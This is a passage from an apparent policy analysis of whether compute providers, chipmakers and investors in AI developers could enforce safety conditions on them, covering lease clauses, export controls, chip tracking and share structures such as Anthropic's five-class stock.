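1. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, or about $1.72 for each dollar it spent on computing.
2. If revenue fell in proportion, losing $3.1 billion of computing a month would cost Anthropic about $5.3 billion in sales.
3. It would save the $3.1 billion in rent, so the net loss would be about $2.2 billion a month.
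4. If it took six months to find replacements, it would lose about $13 billion.

The true figure could be much lower. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. Anthropic could keep most of its sales for a while by moving chips from research to serving customers, although this would delay its next models. It would also have 90 days to prepare. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that lets Anthropic run its work on several makes of chip at different cloud companies.

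The loss could also be higher because spare chips are scarce. About $214 billion of Anthropic's commitments can still be terminated or depend on conditions such as the supplier getting financing or permits. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027, but it could lose SpaceX's computing power months earlier.

Even half of $13 billion would be more than 20 times the $300 million of cover that OpenAI's insurers could withdraw. If losing the lease would cost a developer $13 billion (L), the developer would accept a safety condition costing $500 million if breaking it carried more than about a 4% chance of losing the lease.

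That calculation assumes that a careful developer keeps its chips. When the supplier might leave for other reasons too, only the extra risk that comes from carelessness deters anyone, so the developer complies when

**(p₁ − p₀) × L > C**

where p₁ is the chance of losing the lease if the developer cuts corners and p₀ is the chance if it doesn't. Suppose there is a 30% chance that SpaceX will want its chips back for commercial reasons, and cutting corners raises this to 32%. The two extra percentage points are worth $260 million, so Anthropic would do better to save the $500 million and cut corners. A landlord with an unpredictable temper can have enormous leverage and still give its tenant little reason to be careful.

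SpaceX would also suffer from a cut-off. It now makes more than half its money from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. SpaceX said in June that it could easily find other customers, but Anthropic's fee was then $1.25 billion a month. If SpaceX needed three months to rent out Anthropic's share at the new, higher rate, it would give up about $9 billion. It would probably find a reason to keep Anthropic on after anything short of a public disaster.

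### What a credible clause would contain

SpaceX can agree to precise conditions. Its June contract to rent chips to Google for $920 million a month required it to provide access to the agreed Nvidia chips by September 30, a deadline both sides could check. If SpaceX missed it, Google could end the contract after a one-month grace period, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, explains that Google could instead keep the contract and take fewer chips for a lower fee.

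A safety clause could borrow much of this. It would need:

1. **A specific trigger.** Examples are releasing a model before finishing an agreed list of tests, refusing access to an auditor, or failing to report a serious accident within three days.
2. **An outside inspector.** The auditor would see the developer's test records and give the cloud provider only a pass or a fail, so that a rival landlord learned no trade secrets.
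3. **A neutral judge.** An arbitrator whom both companies had chosen in advance would rule on disputes within a few weeks.
4. **Time to fix the problem, and penalties that grow.** The provider might first stop new training runs, then reduce the number of chips, and only then end the lease. Hospitals and other customers using existing models would keep their service for as long as possible.
5. **A duty to act.** If the arbitrator found a breach, the provider would have to apply the penalty. Equator banks, by contrast, only reserve the right to act.
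6. **Limits on leaving for other reasons.** The provider would give up its right to leave on 90 days' notice, or accept a much longer notice period, so that a careful developer could count on keeping its chips.
7. **A check on the provider's own interest.** It couldn't use the chips it took back to train its own models for, say, a year, though it could rent them to another developer that met the same condition.
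8. **The same published terms for everyone.** They would apply to every large AI customer and to the provider's own lab.

Suppose a developer releases a model with two of its ten agreed tests unfinished. The auditor reports a failure, and the arbitrator confirms it two weeks later. The developer gets 30 days to finish the tests and can't start a new training run during that time. If it finishes on time, it loses a month of training but keeps its lease. The threat of this penalty is believable because the provider would lose almost no rent by imposing it, yet the developer would still want badly to avoid it.

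Anthropic might well welcome such a clause. It has already promised to let outside evaluators in, so passing on their verdict would take little extra effort, and it would no longer depend on Musk's opinion of it. SpaceX has less reason to agree, because it would lose the freedom to take its chips back whenever it needed them, which Musk said was the reason for the agreement's short term.

SpaceX would also have to hold its own model, Grok, to the same tests. Otherwise, the clause would slow Anthropic down while SpaceX kept developing Grok at full speed.

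## Chipmakers and foundries

SpaceX can take back the chips it rents to Anthropic, but Nvidia, which designed them, can't because it has sold them. Chipmakers still look like a stronger chokepoint than any company that rents out chips, because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. They already turn away customers on the US government's behalf, with mixed success, but none has publicly turned one away for training AI carelessly.

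### From ASML's machines to the data centre

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, buys these machines and makes chips that other companies have designed. Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips but owns no chip factory. Server makers then build the chips into computers, which they sell mostly to cloud companies.

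| Stage | Main companies | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| **Extreme ultraviolet machines** | ASML | All of them |
| **Contract chipmaking** | TSMC | 70% of revenue in 2025, and more for the most advanced chips |
| **High-bandwidth memory** | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all |
| **AI chip design** | Nvidia | Over 60% of the world's AI computing power in early 2026 |
| **Custom AI chips** | Google and Amazon, with partners such as Broadcom | Most of the rest |

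The TSMC figure comes from the research firm TrendForce, and the figures for AI computing power come from Epoch AI. TSMC also makes Google's and Amazon's chips, so a developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on TSMC, and through it on ASML.

In theory, this meets Kraakman's third condition, that the target can't get round the gatekeeper, better than anything else in AI. But ASML is several steps removed from AI developers, and when it sells a machine, it doesn't know which of them will use the resulting chips. It could cut off TSMC, but that would hurt every developer. To reach a single careless one, it would have to make TSMC put a safety condition in its contracts with Nvidia, which would put it in its contracts with server makers and cloud companies, and so on down to the developer. With three such links, each enforced 80% of the time, the condition would hold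 in only about half of cases.

Nvidia is much closer to the developers than TSMC is, and it often knows whose data centre its chips are going to. This makes it the more practical enforcer, although developers can avoid Nvidia more easily than they can avoid TSMC.

### What a chipmaker can still withhold

A chipmaker that wants to punish a customer can refuse future deliveries, repairs and software. Future deliveries matter most because developers are growing so fast. Suppose a developer has 500,000 chips and its stock doubles every year. If Nvidia stops supplying it today, and it finds no substitute, it falls behind its plan like this:

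| Time since the cut-off | Chips it planned to have | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 595,000 | 16% |
| **6 months** | 707,000 | 29% |
| **1 year** | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| **2 years** | 2,000,000 | 75% |

If computing power doubles every year, withholding new chips leaves a shortfall of 1 − 2^(−t) after t years. Half of next year's stock has yet to be delivered, so Nvidia still has a lot to withhold. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI computing power was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the shortfall after a year would be about 70%.

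The same table shows that withholding deliveries works slowly. A developer that skips its safety tests next week will still have all 500,000 chips when it releases the model. This measure might deter a company that plans years ahead, but it's nearly useless in an emergency.

Refusing repairs would work even more slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. If every interruption had required a new chip, Meta would have had to replace about 6% of the chips each year.

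Withholding software looks more promising, since Nvidia's chips need its drivers and programming tools, though installed copies keep working without Nvidia's help. Cutting a developer off from updates could also reduce safety, because the developer would miss fixes for security flaws, which might make it easier for someone to steal a dangerous model.

### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

Since 2020 the US has barred foundries that use American technology from making chips for the Chinese electronics company Huawei without a licence. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) made by TSMC.

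TSMC had apparently made the die for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Outside researchers later estimated that TSMC had made two to three million of these dies.

This is discouraging, because TSMC was in a better position than most enforcers. It had the chip's design on file and good reason to obey the law. (Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.) But it did not know who would end up with the chip, and the breach was discovered only when an outsider examined the finished product.

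The Commerce Department responded in January 2025 with a due-diligence rule for foundries. It works by reversing the burden of proof:

1. The foundry must presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process is a restricted AI chip.
2. A designer that the US government trusts can overcome the presumption by vouching for its own chip.
3. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company has to confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
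4. The foundry reports to the government on designers that don't yet have full approval.

A front company could lie to TSMC about its customers, but it would struggle to pass off a chip with 50 billion transistors as one with 20 billion. There is no equally simple way to measure whether a developer trained a model safely.

### Penalties and smuggling

Other suppliers in the chip supply chain have paid penalties for breaking export rules. In July 2025, Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. In February 2026, Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to SMIC, China's largest foundry.

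Smuggling has continued regardless. In December 2025 US prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others over a scheme to divert servers to China, and alleged that the group had set up thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

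These rules, like November's rule on remote access, govern who gets the chips, not how safely the buyer trains its models. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes conditions on remote access and on military users and uses, such as missiles and drones.

### Nvidia's conditions for cloud companies

In November 2026 Nvidia became much more demanding, at least abroad. It mainly targets "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips.

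- **Customer lists.** Neoclouds must say who their customers are, and how much capacity each needs, before Nvidia allocates them any chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, attributes this to The Information, a technology news site, and adds that Nvidia can reclaim chips if the data centre they were meant for runs late.
- **Limits on Chinese business.** Nvidia reportedly set foreign cloud providers a threshold of 51% for revenue from outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*.
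- **Tracking.** NVIDIA announced on November 30 that neoclouds outside the US must use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. It also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

*Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) reports a similar arrangement, in which cloud providers in the region have to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

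These terms show that a chipmaker can do most of what a third-party enforcer of AI safety standards needs to do. Nvidia asks who will use the chips, keeps checking after the sale, and makes supply depend on the answers. It could in principle ask a cloud company for its customers' safety audits as well as their names. The right to reclaim chips also suggests that a contract can let a chipmaker reverse a sale, although chips are far easier to take back from an unfinished building than from a working one.

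For now, the tracking requirement doesn't apply to American data centres, where most frontier developers do most of their work. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, less than half the number Anthropic rents at Colossus 1. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

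Nvidia also had pressing reasons to look strict. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the overhaul departed from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia announced the overhaul the day before Huang faced questions in Congress about Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, and about his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

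### How a chip can show where it is

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that Fleet Intelligence uses data from servers and the delay in their communications to judge whether chips are where they should be. The delay limits how far away a chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted computer in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 200 kilometres away. A round trip to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

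A well-designed system also makes the chip sign its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, to stop a smuggler from answering with a different chip. The smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer.

Voltgrid News reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai. But a chip kept offline won't reply, and a customer in Shanghai may be using a chip in Singapore remotely.

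The Chip Security Act would write such checks into US law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspecting the site, having the company attest to the location, or, toughest of all, making the chip signal its location when it comes online. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's own staff had privately told him that they could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence a few weeks later makes his account more believable.

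The bill wasn't yet law on December 4. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill. One of those two would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other would restrict sales of chipmaking machines and require companies such as ASML to get US permission before servicing restricted ones in China. *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group who saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. That estimate may be a little low, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades.

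### Licences on the chip, and Nvidia's objection

A more powerful idea is to build chips that need permission to run. A secure part of each chip would hold a licence that expired after, say, three months or a set number of calculations. To renew it, the owner would need a new digital signature from the chipmaker or a regulator. Without one, the chip would slow down or stop. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips.

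Licences would let a chipmaker block the use of chips it had already sold, which removes the main weakness of refusing deliveries. A regulator could also make licence renewal depend on an outside safety audit. But licences would work only on chips built to require them. If every new chip required a licence and a developer's stock of chips doubled each year, licences would cover half of its chips after one year and three-quarters after two.

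Nvidia strongly opposes remote shut-off. In August 2025, days after China's internet regulator summoned it over alleged security risks in one of its chips, the company said publicly that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) summarises Nvidia's argument that hackers could use such a feature to get into the chip.

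Nvidia's objection only partly applies to chips that need a licence to run. Nvidia criticised "secret" backdoors, but a licence written into the sales contract wouldn't be secret, and a chip that stops when its licence runs out doesn't need to accept commands from outside. The rest of the objection is sound. Anyone who stole the key that signs the licences could run chips without permission, and an attacker who blocked renewals might shut down hospitals and banks as well as careless developers. Foreign customers would also worry about the US government turning off their data centres, and some would buy Chinese chips instead.

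ASML may already have something similar. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the company could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded. But this capability is meant for war, and using it would stop chip production for everyone.

### No safety condition on a chip sale

No chipmaker or foundry is publicly known to have made a sale depend on how safely the buyer trains or tests its models. A private contract might contain such a condition, since Nvidia hasn't published its terms for allocating chips. But every publicly known condition concerns China, smuggling or commercial matters such as finishing a data centre on time.

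Nvidia develops AI models as well as chips, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists it among twelve companies with a published policy on the severe risks of their own models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, finds that Nvidia's policy includes conditions for halting development but is one of three without capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability that require new precautions. Nvidia would need a more precise standard than its own policy before it could fairly refuse to supply a customer.

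Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate that the US government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully. This position has some merit, since few people would want Nvidia to decide which AI companies may grow. But it means that Nvidia will probably apply government rules to its customers rather than write its own safety rules.

### What Nvidia stands to gain and lose

In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, or about $463 billion at a yearly rate. Even so, R, the revenue it gives up by enforcing, could be quite small at the moment. Faisal reports that demand still exceeds supply, so Nvidia could sell the chips a careless developer would have bought to another customer.

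Nvidia also has an unusually broad interest in avoiding an AI disaster. If a disaster frightened governments and the public enough to cut Nvidia's sales by 20% for a year, the company would lose about $93 billion in sales. Reducing the chance of that by one percentage point would be worth about $930 million in expected sales. An insurer that has sold one developer $1 billion of cover has far less at stake.

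Nvidia plainly isn't keen to enforce safety conditions, although on these numbers it ought to be. One likely reason is that it can't easily tell which developers are careful, so it might upset a good customer for no benefit. Another is that the shortage will eventually end, and a developer that Nvidia has threatened may then order more of its chips from Google or design its own.

Nvidia's record on China also suggests that it fights hard to keep markets open. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, told Huang that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill Banks had sponsored. Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips in China came to $2.4 billion last quarter, about 2% of its revenue, though it presumably hoped to sell far more there. At the same hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of boosting profits "by putting America's national security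 at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If Nvidia resisted limits that senators of both parties regard as vital to national security, it seems unlikely to adopt voluntary ones that nobody has requested.

Nvidia's investments complicate this further, because it owns part of some of the developers it would have to police. It agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic in November 2025 and $30 billion in OpenAI a few months later. If it held 4% of a developer worth $800 billion, its stake would be worth $32 billion. A chip cut-off that reduced the developer's value by a tenth would cost Nvidia $3.2 billion, while a disaster that ruined the developer would cost it the full $32 billion. Counting only its shares, Nvidia would therefore benefit from the cut-off only if it made such a disaster more than ten percentage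 points less likely. Nvidia's loss would be smaller if the developer's customers moved to a rival it also partly owned.

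## Investors in AI developers

Investors seem well placed to slow an AI race because frontier developers repeatedly raise money from them, but so far they have mostly used their power to protect their investments. In 2023 they helped reverse the firing of OpenAI's chief executive. In 2026 they bought $93.5 billion of Anthropic shares that don't let them outvote the company's founders.

An investor or lender has six main ways to press for safety:

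| Tool | How it could serve safety | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Terms at entry** | Refuse to invest unless the developer accepts outside audits | Another investor may not ask for them |
| **Board seat** | Oppose a risky release or replace the chief executive | The investor's director is usually there to protect the investment |
| **Shareholder vote** | Elect cautious directors or demand a report on risks | Founders often hold most of the votes |
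| **Public pressure** | Criticise the company, preferably with other investors | The company can ignore it |
| **Sale of shares** | Sell in protest | Somebody else buys them |
| **Loan covenant** | Demand repayment if the developer skips its safety tests | The lender mainly wants its money back |

### Conditions on new money

OpenAI began as a non-profit and first took outside investment in 2019. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the non-profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, records that OpenAI also advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

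A cap like this can make an investor more cautious. Suppose $10 million invested in a developer would grow to $300 million if the company is careful. If the company is reckless, the investment has a 5% chance of growing to $10 billion and otherwise becomes worthless. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth $500 million on average, so the investor prefers it. With a cap of $1 billion, it is worth only $50 million on average, so the investor prefers the careful plan.

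Later investors used their own investment terms to end this arrangement. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't become a more conventional company within two years. A funding round of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025. OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

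Conditions on new investment can change a developer's whole legal structure. If $20 billion of investment depended on a safety condition that cost $500 million to meet, and the developer couldn't replace the money, a 2.5% chance of losing it would be enough to make compliance worthwhile. But no investor has publicly made a large investment in a frontier developer conditional on safety tests.

### Microsoft and the firing of Sam Altman

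On November 17, 2023, the non-profit's board fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complaining that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft was the largest investor, with $13 billion committed, but it had no board seat and got less than an hour's notice. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), later investigated whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) and press reports give this sequence:

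1. Over the weekend, investors including Thrive Capital, Sequoia and Tiger Global pressed for Altman's return. Thrive had been about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the firing put the sale at risk.
2. On the evening of November 19, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a new AI lab.
3. On November 20, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned.
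4. On November 21, Microsoft confirmed that it would hire any of them who wanted to come. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman was returning and that most of the board would go.

The regulator concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Altman might not have returned to OpenAI without Microsoft's support, but the employees' threat to leave also mattered.

In May 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained his motives while testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he wanted to reassure customers and stop Altman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. GeekWire reports that he also objected to two candidates for the new board because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former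 head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella said OpenAI could have ignored his views, and the CMA agrees that they weren't decisive.

All this pressure was meant to reinstate Altman and keep the business running. The episode didn't clearly test whether investors would overrule a safety decision, because the board hadn't ordered anyone to stop training or releasing a model, though Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The same threat would probably have worked just as well against a board that had fired him for skipping safety tests.

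Microsoft had power over OpenAI in November 2023 mainly because it could hire the staff, had the chips they needed, and held a licence to OpenAI's technology. Its formal rights as an investor mattered little, since they mostly covered standard financial protections. These events are good evidence for the argument in *Amoral Drift* that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against ordinary shareholders but left themselves exposed to a more powerful group, the suppliers and employees who also have a stake in a company's profits, whom the paper calls "superstakeholders".

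### What OpenAI's investors can do now

The 2025 restructuring turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, which Anthropic already was. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. Microsoft got a stake of about 27% but no right to choose directors. Newer investors have since diluted that stake to about 23%. From December 2023 to July 2024, Microsoft had the right to send a non-voting observer to the non-profit's board.

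Microsoft now has more to gain from OpenAI's success and less control over the company. GeekWire reports that OpenAI's restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, and that a later deal ended Microsoft's exclusive licence and let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud company. Microsoft's president had projected in 2023 that its $13 billion investment would return $92 billion even with the caps.

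The safety powers went to the non-profit instead. Its safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, and OpenAI promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the company's directors would disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security. This is more than any investor has obtained. However, the two boards are almost identical. According to Courthouse News, only Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is on the non-profit's board but not the company's.

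Musk, who gave the OpenAI non-profit around $40 million in its early years, sued to hold OpenAI to its original mission. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Before Anthropic listed on the stock market, its investors had a modest formal role. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026), holders of voting preferred shares, the kind sold to investors, elected one of the board's seven directors. Under earlier versions of the company's charter, certain decisions needed approval from either that director or 61% of the board.

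Before its IPO, Anthropic set out to give its founders more votes and outside investors less influence. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes the aim as protecting the company's leaders from outside shareholder pressure. Anthropic then asked existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

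The Anthropic prospectus describes five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| **E** | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | No |
| **F** | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
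| **N** | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| **T** | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |

According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), issuing new stock doesn't dilute the Class F share. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

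The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly 9% of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the general votes. They could therefore defeat a motion requiring Anthropic to pass an outside audit before each release, even if every other shareholder backed it.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, chooses the majority of Anthropic's board. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

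It's also unclear who would make the trustees do their job. *Amoral Drift* cites Anthropic's legal advisers, who say that the company and large long-term shareholders can sue the trustees. Shareholders might do so if the trustees damaged the business, but they have little reason to sue over something dangerous and profitable that the trustees allowed.

This structure protects Anthropic equally from investors who want it to take more risks and those who want it to take fewer, so shareholders can't impose a safety condition that the founders and trustees don't already support. The protection should outlast the founders' special share. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, reports that once that share is gone, Anthropic will elect only about a third of its directors each year, so shareholders will need longer to replace the board.

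### An offering above its range

Investors weren't put off. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that Anthropic's public benefit duties might lead some of them to value the shares less. Besides warning of existential risks, the prospectus said that buyers of Class A shares generally couldn't affect the outcome of any vote. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each but ended up offering 980 million at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

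Anthropic closed the sale on November 20, after the banks running it bought another 147 million shares. Anthropic (2026) puts the total at $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders.

The price doesn't show how seriously investors took the warning. They may have treated it as legal boilerplate or thought the likely profits outweighed the danger. An investor who believes AI could kill everyone also has no financial reason to avoid the shares, because money kept in government bonds would be just as useless afterwards. Share prices are a poor guide to the risk of human extinction, though they can reflect the risk that Anthropic goes bankrupt while its rivals survive.

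Founder control doesn't seem to deter investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. A fund that refused to buy shares with unequal voting rights would have missed some of the most profitable companies.

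Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of Class N shares to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC. The shares carry no vote on Anthropic's conduct. The buyers include several of the chip and cloud companies best placed to stop supplying a careless developer, and the roughly 1.7% of Anthropic they bought in this sale gives them another reason to want it to grow.

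### Votes at the big listed companies

Shareholders in Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Amazon and Microsoft can put forward proposals for other shareholders to vote on. These usually ask the board for a report or a new policy, and the company can ignore the result even if the proposal wins. The main AI proposals of 2024 all lost:

| Company | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
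| **Alphabet** | A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 17.6% |
| **Meta** | A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 16.7% |
| **Amazon** | A board committee on AI | 9.7% |
| **Microsoft** | A report on how it obtains data to train AI | 36% |

None of these asked a company to test its models before release or to delay a release. The most popular was as much about privacy and copyright as about safety.

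Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes at Meta. If he voted against the proposal, at least 43% of the other shareholders' votes must have been in favour. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also hold just over half of its votes. But founder control can't explain the result at Amazon, where each share has one vote, Jeff Bezos owned only about a tenth of the company, and most of the other shareholders didn't want the committee.

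Since 2020, US rules have let a company leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot if it did badly in recent years. If shareholders have voted on a proposal twice, it generally needs to have won at least 15% of the vote the last time. After three or more votes, it needs 25%. To reach 25% at Meta without Zuckerberg's votes, a proposal would need nearly two-thirds of all the other votes.

In February 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also made it easier for companies to keep proposals off the ballot if they concern social issues that aren't significant to the company's own business. That November, the staff announced that they would stop ruling on most exclusions for the coming season. A company that thought it had good grounds could then leave a proposal out, and the shareholder's main remedy was to sue.

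The SEC discouraged private pressure as well. Under guidance from February 2025, a fund that owns more than 5% of a company may have to disclose much more if it ties its votes to a change in the company's policy. BlackRock and Vanguard, two of the largest fund managers, briefly suspended meetings with companies while they worked out what they could still say.

### Selling in protest

Shareholders who can't win a vote can sell their shares, but this doesn't take any money away from the developer. The banks that sold their shares of the Dakota Access loan didn't take money away from the pipeline either. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake of about 8% in Anthropic in 2024, other investors paid roughly $1.3 billion for it. FTX was raising cash for its creditors, but a sale in protest would also have just transferred the shares to other investors.

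Investors who sell their shares in protest could hurt a developer by lowering the price at which it issues new ones. If Anthropic wanted to raise $50 billion and protest selling had pushed its share price down by 5%, it would have to issue extra shares worth about $2.6 billion at the old price, about five times the $500 million cost of the safety condition in the earlier examples. However, the price would have to stay down until Anthropic needed the money, and the lower price would give investors who didn't share the protesters' concern a reason to buy.

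### Lenders and data centre debt

Lenders have a stronger financial reason than shareholders to be cautious. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion owes $100 billion, so its shares are worth $1.4 trillion. Rushing out a new model has a 95% chance of raising the company's value to $1.7 trillion and a 5% chance of making it worthless. The shares would then be worth $1.52 trillion on average, so shareholders gain. The lenders can't get more than the $100 billion plus interest, and they take on a 5% chance of losing it.

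No published bond or data centre loan is known to contain a covenant about how a developer tests or releases its models. Private agreements might, but outsiders rarely see them. For example, OpenAI obtained a $4.4 billion credit line from a group of banks in 2024, according to the CMA, but the published version of the CMA's decision doesn't give the terms.

Most data centre loans are only indirectly connected to the AI developer, because the borrower is often a company that owns the building and rents it out. Its lenders want it to finish construction on time and collect enough rent. For example, if rent is $1.3 billion a year and debt payments are $1 billion, the loan contract might require rent to stay at least 1.2 times debt payments. A safety covenant would bind the developer only if the lease also included it, and enforcing it could mean evicting the tenant whose rent repays the loan.

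Large technology companies' bonds are even less promising, because they usually carry few covenants of any kind. Microsoft and Alphabet are profitable enough that investors will lend to them without many conditions.

Sustainability-linked bonds offer a possible model. The borrower pays more interest if it misses a target, such as a cut in emissions. The Italian energy company Enel missed one of its targets for 2023, and the interest on the bonds tied to that target rose by a quarter of a percentage point. The interest on an AI developer's bond could rise in the same way if an outside auditor found that the developer had skipped a test.

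On $20 billion of bonds, an extra quarter of a point of interest costs $50 million a year, a tenth of what the safety condition costs in the earlier examples. The penalty would need to be 2.5 points to match the cost of the safety condition.

### Whether investors slow the race or drive it

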